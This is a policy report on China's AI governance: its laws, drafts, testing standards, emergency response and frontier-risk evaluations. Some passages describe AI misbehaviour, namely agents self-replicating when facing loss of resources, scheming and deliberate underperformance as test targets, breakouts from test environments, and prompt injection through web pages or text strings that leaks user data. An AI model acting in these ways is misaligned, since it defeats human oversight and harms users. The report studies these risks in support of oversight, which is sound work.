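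The rule on banned content is stricter than the rule on accuracy. A provider breaches the content rule if its service produces a banned statement. The accuracy rule only requires the provider to take effective measures to improve accuracy, so a provider whose chatbot invents a court case has not necessarily broken it.

Providers must also act against users they find using the service for illegal activity, for example by warning or suspending them, and must keep records and report the matter. If a provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and tell the regulator.

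Article 17 applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning they can influence what many people think or help them to organise. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase, but a general chatbot that discusses current affairs would surely qualify, while a tool that only draws floor plans might not. The April 2023 draft required every provider to apply to the CAC for an assessment before launch (Library of Congress, 2023).

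The Article 17 test depends on a service's influence on the public, not on the model's technical power. A mediocre chatbot with a large audience has to go through the assessment, but a far more capable model would not have to just because it can find and exploit software flaws.

The Measures set no fines of their own. Regulators use the penalties in existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, circulate criticism or order corrections. They can also suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

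The Measures do not cover internal use or research as long as the organisation does not offer the service to the public. If a bank gives its staff a model that summarises loan files, the Measures do not apply unless it also puts the model in its customers' app. They also do not apply to a developer that is still training and testing a model.

The exclusion fits the problems officials had in mind in 2023. The official question-and-answer document, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination. Most of these harms reach people through a product. A model that breaks out of a test environment can do damage before any product exists, and the Measures do not cover that stage. Other rules still do, including those on cybersecurity, personal information and ethics review.

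### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety oversight, and to supporting research, data and computing power.

The article's grammatical subject is the state, so a developer can hardly violate it. The Interim Measures, by contrast, set requirements for providers. The newsletter AI Safety in China adds that the article is in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which lists general government actions. It concludes that the article creates no binding obligations for developers and does not directly address specific dangers such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

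The article could still matter later. The CAC needs a basis in higher law to create new obligations, and it might cite the state's duty under the article to monitor and assess AI risks. It is uncertain whether such a general sentence would support a demanding rule, such as compulsory testing of unreleased models.

### Who pays for the damage now

People harmed by AI can already sue under general civil law. *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026), by the law firm Chang Tsi & Partners, counts more than sixty publicly reported AI cases up to August 2026. On 7 September, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions telling judges how to apply existing law to such cases.

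By default, AI providers are liable only if they are at fault. In one reported case, a court found a provider not liable because it had clearly warned users about its model's limitations. In another, a search platform lost a defamation suit after combining false AI-generated text with a photograph of the claimant.

Product liability, which depends on whether a product was defective, covers only AI in physical form. A patient injured by a surgical robot could rely on it, but one who followed a chatbot's bad advice would normally have to show that the provider was at fault.

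The court's opinions, whose text appears in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026), make users liable for the harm if they deliberately prompt a model into producing content that violates another person's rights. The provider is also liable if it does not promptly stop the output or block the prompts after the victim notifies it.

The National Data Administration took a similar approach in a draft policy of 26 November 2026, which IT之家 reproduces. AI companies would have to take reasonable measures against banned or infringing output, and doing so could reduce or remove their liability.

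### What the scholars proposed

The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023. Two months later the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, published a model law by a group of experts. A second group, led by Zhang Linghan, circulated its own draft in March 2024. These drafts have no official standing, but some of the people who wrote them advise the government, and the second group included an engineer from CAICT.

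The draft *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reserves the heaviest duties for "critical AI". This includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (general models on which other products are built) above a certain level of computing power, size and use. That level is to be set later. Unlike the Article 17 test, this definition could cover a model because of how powerful it is.

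A company with critical AI would have to do the following:

- register it on a national platform
- name a person responsible for its protection and publish that person's contact details
- assess its risks at least once a year and report to the regulator
- tell users about security risks and give them a way to supervise the system
- keep an emergency plan and activate it as soon as a security incident occurs

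A separate article would require developers of general-purpose AI to use methods such as value alignment and to report the results of regular safety assessments. For serious violations of the law, regulators could fine a company up to RMB 50 million (about US$7 million) or 5% of its previous year's turnover.

The draft makes users liable for misusing AI, and providers can also be liable if they fail to act. If someone uses an image generator to defame a neighbour, for example, the user is liable, and a provider that knew or should have known about it and did nothing shares the liability in full. If the generator counts as critical AI, the provider has to prove that it was not at fault, whereas under the present default the neighbour has to prove that it was. Courts could add punitive damages in serious cases where a company knew of a significant safety risk and ignored it.

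A foundation model's supplier would share liability if it failed to act when it knew, or should have known, that a customer was breaking the law with a product built on the model. This rule would not apply to open-source models. A later article excludes scientific research and "free and open-source AI" from the law altogether. A developer such as Moonshot might therefore escape most of the duties by giving its model away, depending on how courts read "free and open-source". It is also unclear whether testing a future commercial product would count as research.

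Zhang seems to have since become more concerned about this. In 2025, Zhang published an article in *Science* with Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of the earlier model law, and co-authors from companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. They acknowledged that misuse of open-source models could pose "extreme risks". According to AI Safety in China, they also suggested a more cautious approach to frontier models and asked developers for better evidence of their safety measures.

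In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a short basic law instead. Its test for high-risk AI includes a capacity for social mobilisation, which is also the concern behind Article 17.

Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes at or linked to the university followed in October with version 1.0 of an expert draft. Scholars told Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, that the draft has specific provisions protecting users' rights. They said it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms (Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*, 2026).

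### What the government has announced

Officials became more definite about AI legislation during 2026. In March, Justice Minister He Rong promised only to speed up research on it, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 27 May, Vice Minister Wu Zeng listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

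The fullest statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC. Wang said China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Safety standards and ethical norms would cover the whole life cycle of AI.

Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report, adds that companies would get transition periods and guidance. Each sector would have regulatory sandboxes, where firms could test products and correct mistakes under supervision. Officials would regularly review the rules and change those that no longer fit. In return, developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

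Standards for the whole life cycle would be the largest change, because they could cover the training and testing that the Interim Measures leave out. But Wang made the remarks at a press conference, and they are not binding. Companies do not yet know whether the standards will be mandatory, which incidents they will have to disclose, or what would happen if they concealed one. Bloomberg, cited by the South Korean broadcaster SBS in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, linked the plans to Beijing's awareness that AI could escape control or help with cyberattacks.

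No official draft of the law had appeared by early December 2026. On 16 October the State Council approved bills on teachers and prices for submission to the legislature, but at the same meeting it discussed AI only as a matter of policy, Lianhe Zaobao reports. On 6 November the NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement establishing WAICO, but the laws it passed that day, listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), did not include one on AI. On 4 December Greenberg Traurig still described China as having no dedicated national AI law. A bill normally needs three readings, so an AI law looks unlikely to pass before mid-2027.

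The government has moved faster on exports. The commerce ministry's draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including attack tools. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict core technology for models with at least 2 trillion parameters that were trained on "important data", and for models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Technology that is already open source is exempt here too. Exporters had to register from the day the draft came out, although the public could comment until 15 November. The government has proposed export thresholds based on a model's size and ability, but no binding domestic safety rule uses them.

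### One law or many

Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) describes an early consensus among Chinese scholars that China should neither expect to pass a single comprehensive AI law in one step nor let the technology develop unchecked. Chang Tsi & Partners sees no consensus on whether China needs an AI statute at all.

Supporters of a general law complain that the current rules overlap and leave gaps. A provider of a talking companion app has to follow separate rules on generated content, labels, companions and personal data, some of which require their own assessments. A risk that crosses several ministries' fields may end up being no ministry's responsibility. The *Science* article proposes simplifying and harmonising the existing rules, possibly through one consolidated law. A new law would help only if it replaced some of the old procedures, since adding to them would give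 companies more paperwork.

Legal rank is another reason. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted by Procuratorate Daily, notes that the Interim Measures are only a departmental rule. A court can use them to judge how careful a provider should have been, but not as the direct basis for deciding a copyright claim. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a commentary by AFD China on Mondaq, also recommends eventually moving the rules on registration and security assessment into higher-level law, but only after sector rules are written. A State Council regulation would raise their rank more quickly than a law, since it would not need a vote in the legislature.

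One argument for separate rules, made by AFD China, is that industries carry such different risks that a comprehensive law tends to become too general. But a comprehensive law can have special chapters. Zhang and colleagues include articles on medicine, self-driving vehicles, news and the courts, although most are only a few sentences long and would need detailed rules anyway.

Timing is harder to settle. Several experts described the Collingridge dilemma to Procuratorate Daily. Regulators can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know its risks, and by the time they do, changing it is expensive. According to People's Daily Online, Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, called perfect early rules "unrealistic and potentially stifling". Separate rules are also faster to write. The Interim Measures took about three months from public draft to final text.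 Local laws can also serve as trials. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine Liaowang, describes them as scouting the way for future safety regulation.

The regular reviews and sandboxes that Wang announced would partly answer this objection, because they make a law easier to correct. A short basic law would also go out of date more slowly than a detailed one. But it might have the same problem as Article 20, which directs the state to act without specifying what companies must do.

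Separate rules for each use of AI have worked fairly well for harms from recognisable products, such as deepfakes or virtual partners. They work badly for unreleased models, which don't yet have a use to regulate. This is the best reason for a general law, or at least for a State Council regulation on developing and testing powerful models.

### Which risks carry enforceable duties

The table lists the main instruments, with the date each took effect or, for policies, guidance and drafts, the date of publication.

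| Instrument | Date | Binding on companies? | Misuse | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | 2022 | Yes | Yes, content | No | Partly: users can switch recommendations off |
| Rules on deepfakes | 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes | Yes, mainly content | Partly: accuracy, discrimination | Partly: overreliance by minors |
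| Labelling rules and GB 45438-2025 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes, deception | No | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, general duties | Amended January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly: network security | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | January 2026 | No, addressed to the state | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms |
| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Yes | Project by project | Project by project | Project by project |
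| Agent policy | May 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| AI companion rules | July 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes, emotional dependence |
| Supreme People's Court opinions | September 2026 | Indirectly, through the courts | Yes | Yes, after harm | No |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employment guidelines | October 2026 | Mostly not | No | No | Yes, job losses |
| Draft export controls | October 2026 | Registration only while in draft | Yes | Human control is a stated aim | No |
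| Mandatory standard on agent safety | In drafting | Not yet | Yes | Yes | No |

Chinese law imposes far more enforceable duties for misuse than for any other risk category, but most of the AI-specific ones concern content. Apart from the rules on content and labels, the binding rules on misuse are mostly the ordinary law on crime and network security.

On systemic risk, the companion rules are detailed and enforceable, while job losses are covered almost entirely by guidance. The binding rules on malfunction are weakest for its most serious form. Providers must work to improve accuracy and reduce discrimination, and companies may have to pay compensation after an accident. But no binding AI rule yet requires a developer to show before release that people can stop its model, unless an ethics committee asks for it. The agent standard may be the first to require this, and only for agents offered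 to the public.

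## Testing, risk monitoring and emergency response

Chinese regulators require companies to test many AI products before launch, but the tests mainly concern the content of a model's answers. Before releasing a general chatbot in mainland China, for example, a company must pass the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, because a chatbot can influence public opinion. The most detailed criteria are in GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

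The standard is voluntary, but it was written to support registration and testing. The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some of the companies being tested helped write the standard.

### The 31 risks and the question banks

An appendix sorts the 31 risks into five groups and gives a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
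|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, spreading harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violation of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | 20 |
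| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

These questions form the main bank, which must contain at least 2,000 questions. The minimums add up to 1,130, of which 850 concern the first two groups. Testers use this bank to measure the share of answers free of all 31 risks, which the standard calls the qualified rate.

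Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the chatbot refuses. One contains questions it should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, including questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes. Without this second bank, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything political about China.

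The company must also check its training data. It must sample each source and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

### A fail and a pass

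People assess the chatbot's answers to at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and software assesses its answers to at least 1,000. In each assessment, at least 90% of the answers must pass. Testers also draw at least 300 questions from each refusal bank. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

In this invented example, the company's first version is very cautious. The second is the same chatbot after retraining.

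| Test | Pass mark | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, checked by people | At least 900 of 1,000 | 968 | 934 |
| Clean answers, checked by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 975 | 921 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 285 of 300 | 298 | 288 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 15 of 300 | 27 | 12 |
| Result | All four needed | Fail | Pass |

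The first version gives fewer bad answers but fails because it refuses 9% of the questions it should answer. The second passes even though it gives at least roughly twice as many bad answers. To pass this part of the assessment, the company must also show that it has measures to improve accuracy and labels generated images and video correctly.

A sensible company would aim well above the pass marks. A chatbot that refuses exactly 95% of forbidden questions in the long run would refuse at least 285 out of a sample of 300 only slightly more than half the time, because some samples are harder than others.

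The two refusal percentages have a weaker status than the 90% rule because they appear in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% rule is in the main text. For refusals, the main text sets no percentages and only requires providers to refuse questions that are clearly extreme or clearly designed to obtain illegal content, and to answer all others.

### What a pass leaves open

The qualified rate is one average across all 31 risks, and it gives an answer that incites terrorism the same weight as one that leaks a business plan. A chatbot can therefore do very badly on one risk and still pass. If 20 of the 2,000 questions concern trade secrets and the chatbot answers all of them badly, its expected score falls by only one percentage point.

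A company that assesses itself can also write its own test questions. The standard sets the size and coverage of the question banks and calls for monthly updates, but two companies with equal scores may have used tests of very different difficulty. Regulators and outside testers can use the same methods to check the results.

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns hacking, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. A catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit could cover instructions for a bomb, but it doesn't measure how much a model could help someone build one. According to Zhang and colleagues, TC260 had raised such dangers in a February 2024 draft, where it asked providers to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. The final standard contains no such passage.

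Enforcement is also uncertain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the standard as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). In an introductory note, it questions whether the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. A company is supposed to repeat the safety assessment after every important update, a heavy burden for a developer that releases one every few weeks.

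### AI in the national emergency system

A chatbot that has passed testing can still go wrong once millions of people use it. Speaking to the Politburo in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The first is meant to detect a problem, the second to alert the people who may be affected, and the third to limit the damage. In a white paper on national security the following month, the State Council promised "rapid, effective response" for new technologies such as AI.

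The party and the State Council had already brought AI into the general emergency system in February 2025, when their National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, by which the researchers mean events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

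The list alone is rather weak evidence for this. It includes earthquakes and infectious diseases, which can kill thousands, but also network data security incidents, which usually kill no one. The list shows that officials expect AI emergencies of some kind, but not how large they expect them to be.

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery and rebuilding. TC260 used the same phases in its non-binding guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025.

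TC260 took its ten types of incident from the existing standard GB/T 20986-2023. AI Safety in China condenses them into three: harmful content, data security incidents such as leaks and poisoning, and cyberattacks. An incident's severity depends on the business loss, the harm to society and the importance of the affected services or data.

The four incident levels, from most to least severe, are "especially major", "major", "significant" and "general". Large-scale AI misinformation that threatened national security would be "especially major", and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be "major".

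### An imagined leak

Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example now has five million users and remembers their past conversations. An attacker finds a string of text that makes the chatbot reveal other people's chats. Overnight the attacker copies the conversations of 600,000 users, many of whom had asked about illnesses or debts.

This is a data security incident, although the attacker's method would also fit under cyberattacks. The data are sensitive, the company will probably lose customers, and the victims may face blackmail. The case closely matches TC260's example of a major incident, so level 2 is the natural grade. If the attacker had obtained only 30 people's chats, level 3 or 4 would be more reasonable.

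The company should have started preparing long before the leak. In the preparation phase, it sets up a response team, decides who must be told about what, holds drills and keeps its library of test questions up to date. In the monitoring phase, software tracks the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, and system traffic. A sudden flood of near-identical requests should set off an alarm.

Once staff confirm the leak, they grade it, activate the plan and contain the damage. They might switch off the memory function or suspend the whole service, and later retrain the model. To follow the guidelines, they must also notify the regulator. During recovery, the company investigates the cause, revises its manual and adds the attacker's text to its tests.

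Zhang and colleagues propose adding "blameless" reviews, which look for the cause of a failure without punishing the people involved. An engineer who expects to be fired for a mistake has good reason to hide it. They also suggest regular exercises that simulate past incidents and near misses.

The release test would probably not have caught this flaw. It requires at least 20 questions on privacy, but an attack can depend on one odd string of characters that no tester has thought of. Monitoring is therefore needed to find some of the problems that testing misses.

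The guidelines are less useful if the company no longer controls the model. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and don't mention loss of control. A company could record an AI agent's break-in as a cyberattack, but it can suspend the service only if the agent still depends on the company's servers. The newsletter still expects that the response teams and reporting channels could later help with more dangerous incidents.

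Open-weight models cause a similar difficulty, because the company cannot monitor or switch off other people's copies. The release standard has rules for models on phones and other devices, including official activation, safety updates and logs, but a user who modifies a downloaded model can leave these out.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models. According to AI Safety in China, they think China cannot adequately track how such models spread. They would grade models by capability and distribution. For example, a powerful model that anyone could download would rank above an equally powerful one with restricted access. They do not yet consider it urgent to regulate open models, but they warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

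### Early warning in practice

Chinese agencies issued security warnings about the AI agent OpenClaw as it spread in early 2026. On 5 February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions. In mid-March, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that cause OpenClaw to leak data. It also said that the agent could misunderstand a user and delete emails or important business data.

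A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the Chinese nickname for the agent OpenClaw. The phrase soon passed one million views on the social platform Xiaohongshu. Regulators also restricted OpenClaw at government agencies and state-owned companies.

The agencies reached a large audience and then gave more practical help. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide that covers the agent's use from installation to removal. However, CNCERT's detailed warning came more than five weeks after the first technical one, and by then many people had given the agent access to their computers. An early warning system for faster-moving dangers would have to issue warnings within hours or days.

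### CAICT's evaluations and TC260's working group

CAICT tests models for a different purpose from the Article 17 assessment. Companies choose to take part, and CAICT gives them certificates to show customers. It recruits many of these companies through the state-backed AI Industry Alliance.

For the first round of 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July. The tests covered five categories: models, platforms for building them, applications such as AI smartphones, AI tools for security work, and AI infrastructure. ChinAI rated CAICT's programme the best of three Chinese programmes for regular updates, but noted that most of its reported results are anonymous, as they were in the 2025 coding test.

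The programme can find problems that a test of ordinary answers would miss. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model gave harmful answers three times as often when testers tried to trick it. Its November 2025 report also described how Peking University researchers found that a harmless-looking request about the distance between two paths in a tree made DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. An attacker could use such a flaw to waste a company's computing power without getting the model to produce any forbidden text.

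In February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added three areas to the earlier tests of content, resistance to attack and applications. "Frontier safety" covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. "Scenario safety" covers uses in industries such as energy, finance and transport. The third area covers agents and the platforms that run them.

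AI Safety in China reported that the test categories CAICT planned for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark. The first-quarter results concerned agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. This difference matters because the release standard concentrates on what a chatbot writes, while an agent can do damage without writing anything offensive.

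On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up an AI safety working group, WG9, to take over from a group that had also handled quantum computing and other new technologies. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security.

At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Mutual recognition would let a developer test a model once and use the result in several markets. This would be hard for the current Chinese test, since few other governments would accept a mark for compliance with socialist core values. Tests of hacking or biological knowledge would be much easier to share.

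The standards on TC260's priority list for 2026 are more conventional. They cover the grading of applications, companies' safety capabilities, humanlike companions, agents, safety guardrails, and data and personal information. Of these topics, agents are the closest to Zhou's concern. The list has no standard for measuring whether an unreleased model could help make a weapon or resist human control.

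### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have gone further in measuring such dangers. In July 2025, they published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. Concordia is a social enterprise with no state power to make a company submit a model or delay a launch. The laboratory is a nonprofit research institute, but Zhou's position at TC260 gives it a fairly direct way to bring its ideas into state standards.

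The framework sets yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, which mark unacceptable dangers. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and supervision before going on. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further work on it or keep it from the public.

In biology, for example, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Zhang and colleagues explain that the framework links this red line to tests such as WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which uses biological research tasks.

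Test scores are hard to turn into decisions. A model might answer 80% of the questions correctly and still not help a beginner in a laboratory, where practical skill also matters. A better test would compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine and textbooks, but such studies are slow and expensive, and biological ones need great care.

The website for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risk. These are close to the international categories, except that the framework divides malfunction into accidents and loss of control. This division is practical because a power station operator needs protection against a model's mistakes, while a laboratory that trains agents also has to consider whether they might undermine its control.

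The tests cover less ground than the four categories. They measure seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical knowledge
- persuasion and manipulation
- scheming, which includes lying under pressure and deliberately doing badly on a test
- AI research that escapes human control
- self-replication
- fraud by groups of agents

Most of these concern misuse or loss of control. None measures job losses or emotional dependence, which develop across a whole society and would not appear in a test of one model.

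When the laboratory first applied its lines in July 2025, no model crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026 as version 1.5, which the website describes as an incremental update with more recent models and tests. Both rounds came before the break-outs from test environments in the summer of 2026, so their results are a poor guide to the newest models.

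Another study by the laboratory tested AI agents for self-replication. The researchers put agents in two situations where copying themselves might seem useful. In one, demand on a system suddenly rose. In the other, the agent was about to lose some of its computing resources. The researchers checked whether each agent decided it had to act, formed an intention to copy itself, succeeded, and verified that the copy served its purpose. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, according to AI Safety in China.

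The result shows that models may try to copy themselves without being told to, but not that a copy could survive outside the experiment, where it would need computing power, money or stolen access and would have to avoid detection. The laboratory therefore measures both the ability and the inclination to self-replicate, because a model with only one is less dangerous than a model with both.

### Concordia's risk monitor

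A single test soon goes out of date, so Concordia also tracks how models change over time. The first report from its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, on the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform measures cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia called it the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

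Each model receives a capability score, which reflects what it can do, such as exploit a software flaw, and a safety score, which reflects its safeguards, such as how often it refuses a harmful request. Concordia also publishes a risk index for each of the four areas. The results fit an index that rises with capability and falls with better safeguards, since the GPT and Claude families consistently had low indices even though the most capable models were mostly closed.

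Concordia also identifies models on a "risk Pareto frontier". A model is on it if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, model B scores 70 and 60, and model C scores 60 and 30. B is off the frontier because A is more capable and less safe. C is on the frontier because A and B, though more capable, are also safer. Concordia can therefore pick out the models that most need attention without deciding how many points of safety would offset a point of capability.

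*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of the first report, reports that the highest risk index rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures are based on the highest value reached so far, so one very risky model can raise them even if most others become safer.

The trends also differed between companies. The cyberattack, biology and chemistry indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell. The biology index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan, as did the loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok. Open-weight and closed models had broadly similar capability and safety scores. Models that reason before answering were much more capable than others but about equally safe, and they made up most of the risk frontier.

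Safeguards in biology were especially weak. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, while 35% refused less than 20%. A model could therefore pass the Chinese release test, which requires refusals of politically forbidden questions, and still answer most dangerous questions about biology.

The platform used honesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, which is reasonable because a model that lies about its abilities or actions is harder to supervise. Four models scored above 80 on the honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. But honesty is an indirect measure, since an honest agent could still ignore a stop command. A model that recognised the test might also behave better than usual.

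AI Safety in China reported on 29 May that the trends had diverged by the first quarter of 2026, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers can collect harmful questions and train a model to refuse them, but have no equally direct way to train it to remain under control in situations nobody has foreseen.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Models had become much more capable by then, so a sharp rise is plausible. However, part of the rise may come from the new version, because changing the tests or scoring can change an index even if the models stay the same.

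Concordia also publishes AI Safety in China, so the newsletter's reports on the platform are Concordia's account of its own work. Many of the tests use public benchmarks, so other researchers can repeat them. However, public questions can end up in a model's training data and make its score less meaningful.

### Should developers commit to thresholds in advance?

Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese developers use frontier safety policies to decide how they will respond to a dangerous capability before a model has it. In these documents, a company names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and says what it will do if a model reaches one. For instance, the chatbot's maker might promise not to publish the weights of any model that gives untrained people working attack code in more than half of their attempts. CAICT's coding test already measured something similar.

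The proposal would add two steps to the existing registration process. Companies would have to submit a frontier safety policy with their other documents, and regulators would add tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment, which already covers 31 risks. The policy would have to include several thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the company also had plans for its next models. Regulators could set the thresholds or let companies choose them.

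People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on such a plan. An official who considers loss of control remote can accept a rule that applies only if tests detect it. The plan also fits the first two phases of China's emergency system, because the company prepares its response in advance and regular testing provides the warning. The company would find it harder to make a good decision after a dangerous result, with a launch date approaching and competitors close behind.

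There are precedents abroad. California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to define risk levels based on their models' capabilities.

Voluntary policies have been less encouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve of them and found many commitments too vague to tell what a company would do or whether it had done it. The median policy scored about 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score only 54%.

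Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. A company that pauses may lose ground to rivals that continue. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the policies should be compulsory. A legal duty on every Chinese developer would remove the advantage one could gain over domestic rivals by breaking a promise, though it would not bind foreign competitors.

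A legal duty would also need good tests. Thresholds work only for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and a company that tests its own model has an incentive to find that it falls below the threshold. Fixed government thresholds would give companies less discretion but could soon become outdated. Independent testers could help if they had enough access to the model and the company could not choose which results to publish.

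The main weakness of using the registration process is its timing. Zhang and colleagues want safety measures throughout research and development, but a company registers a service only when it is ready to offer it to the public. A law could apply the thresholds during training. According to AI Safety in China, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed something similar in spring 2026, when they called for foundation model developers to monitor and assess extreme risks throughout a model's life.

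Chinese companies are behind the leading Western ones in publishing safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but none from mainland China. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks. None of them had done so by December 2025, but neither had five other signatories, so the problem was not limited to Chinese companies.

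Test results are scarce too. Concordia found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published evaluations of their models' risks, according to a June 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues. That count predates the hacking results that Moonshot released with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. For more recent evidence on disclosure, the Future of Life Institute sent a survey to nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, and neither did xAI or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

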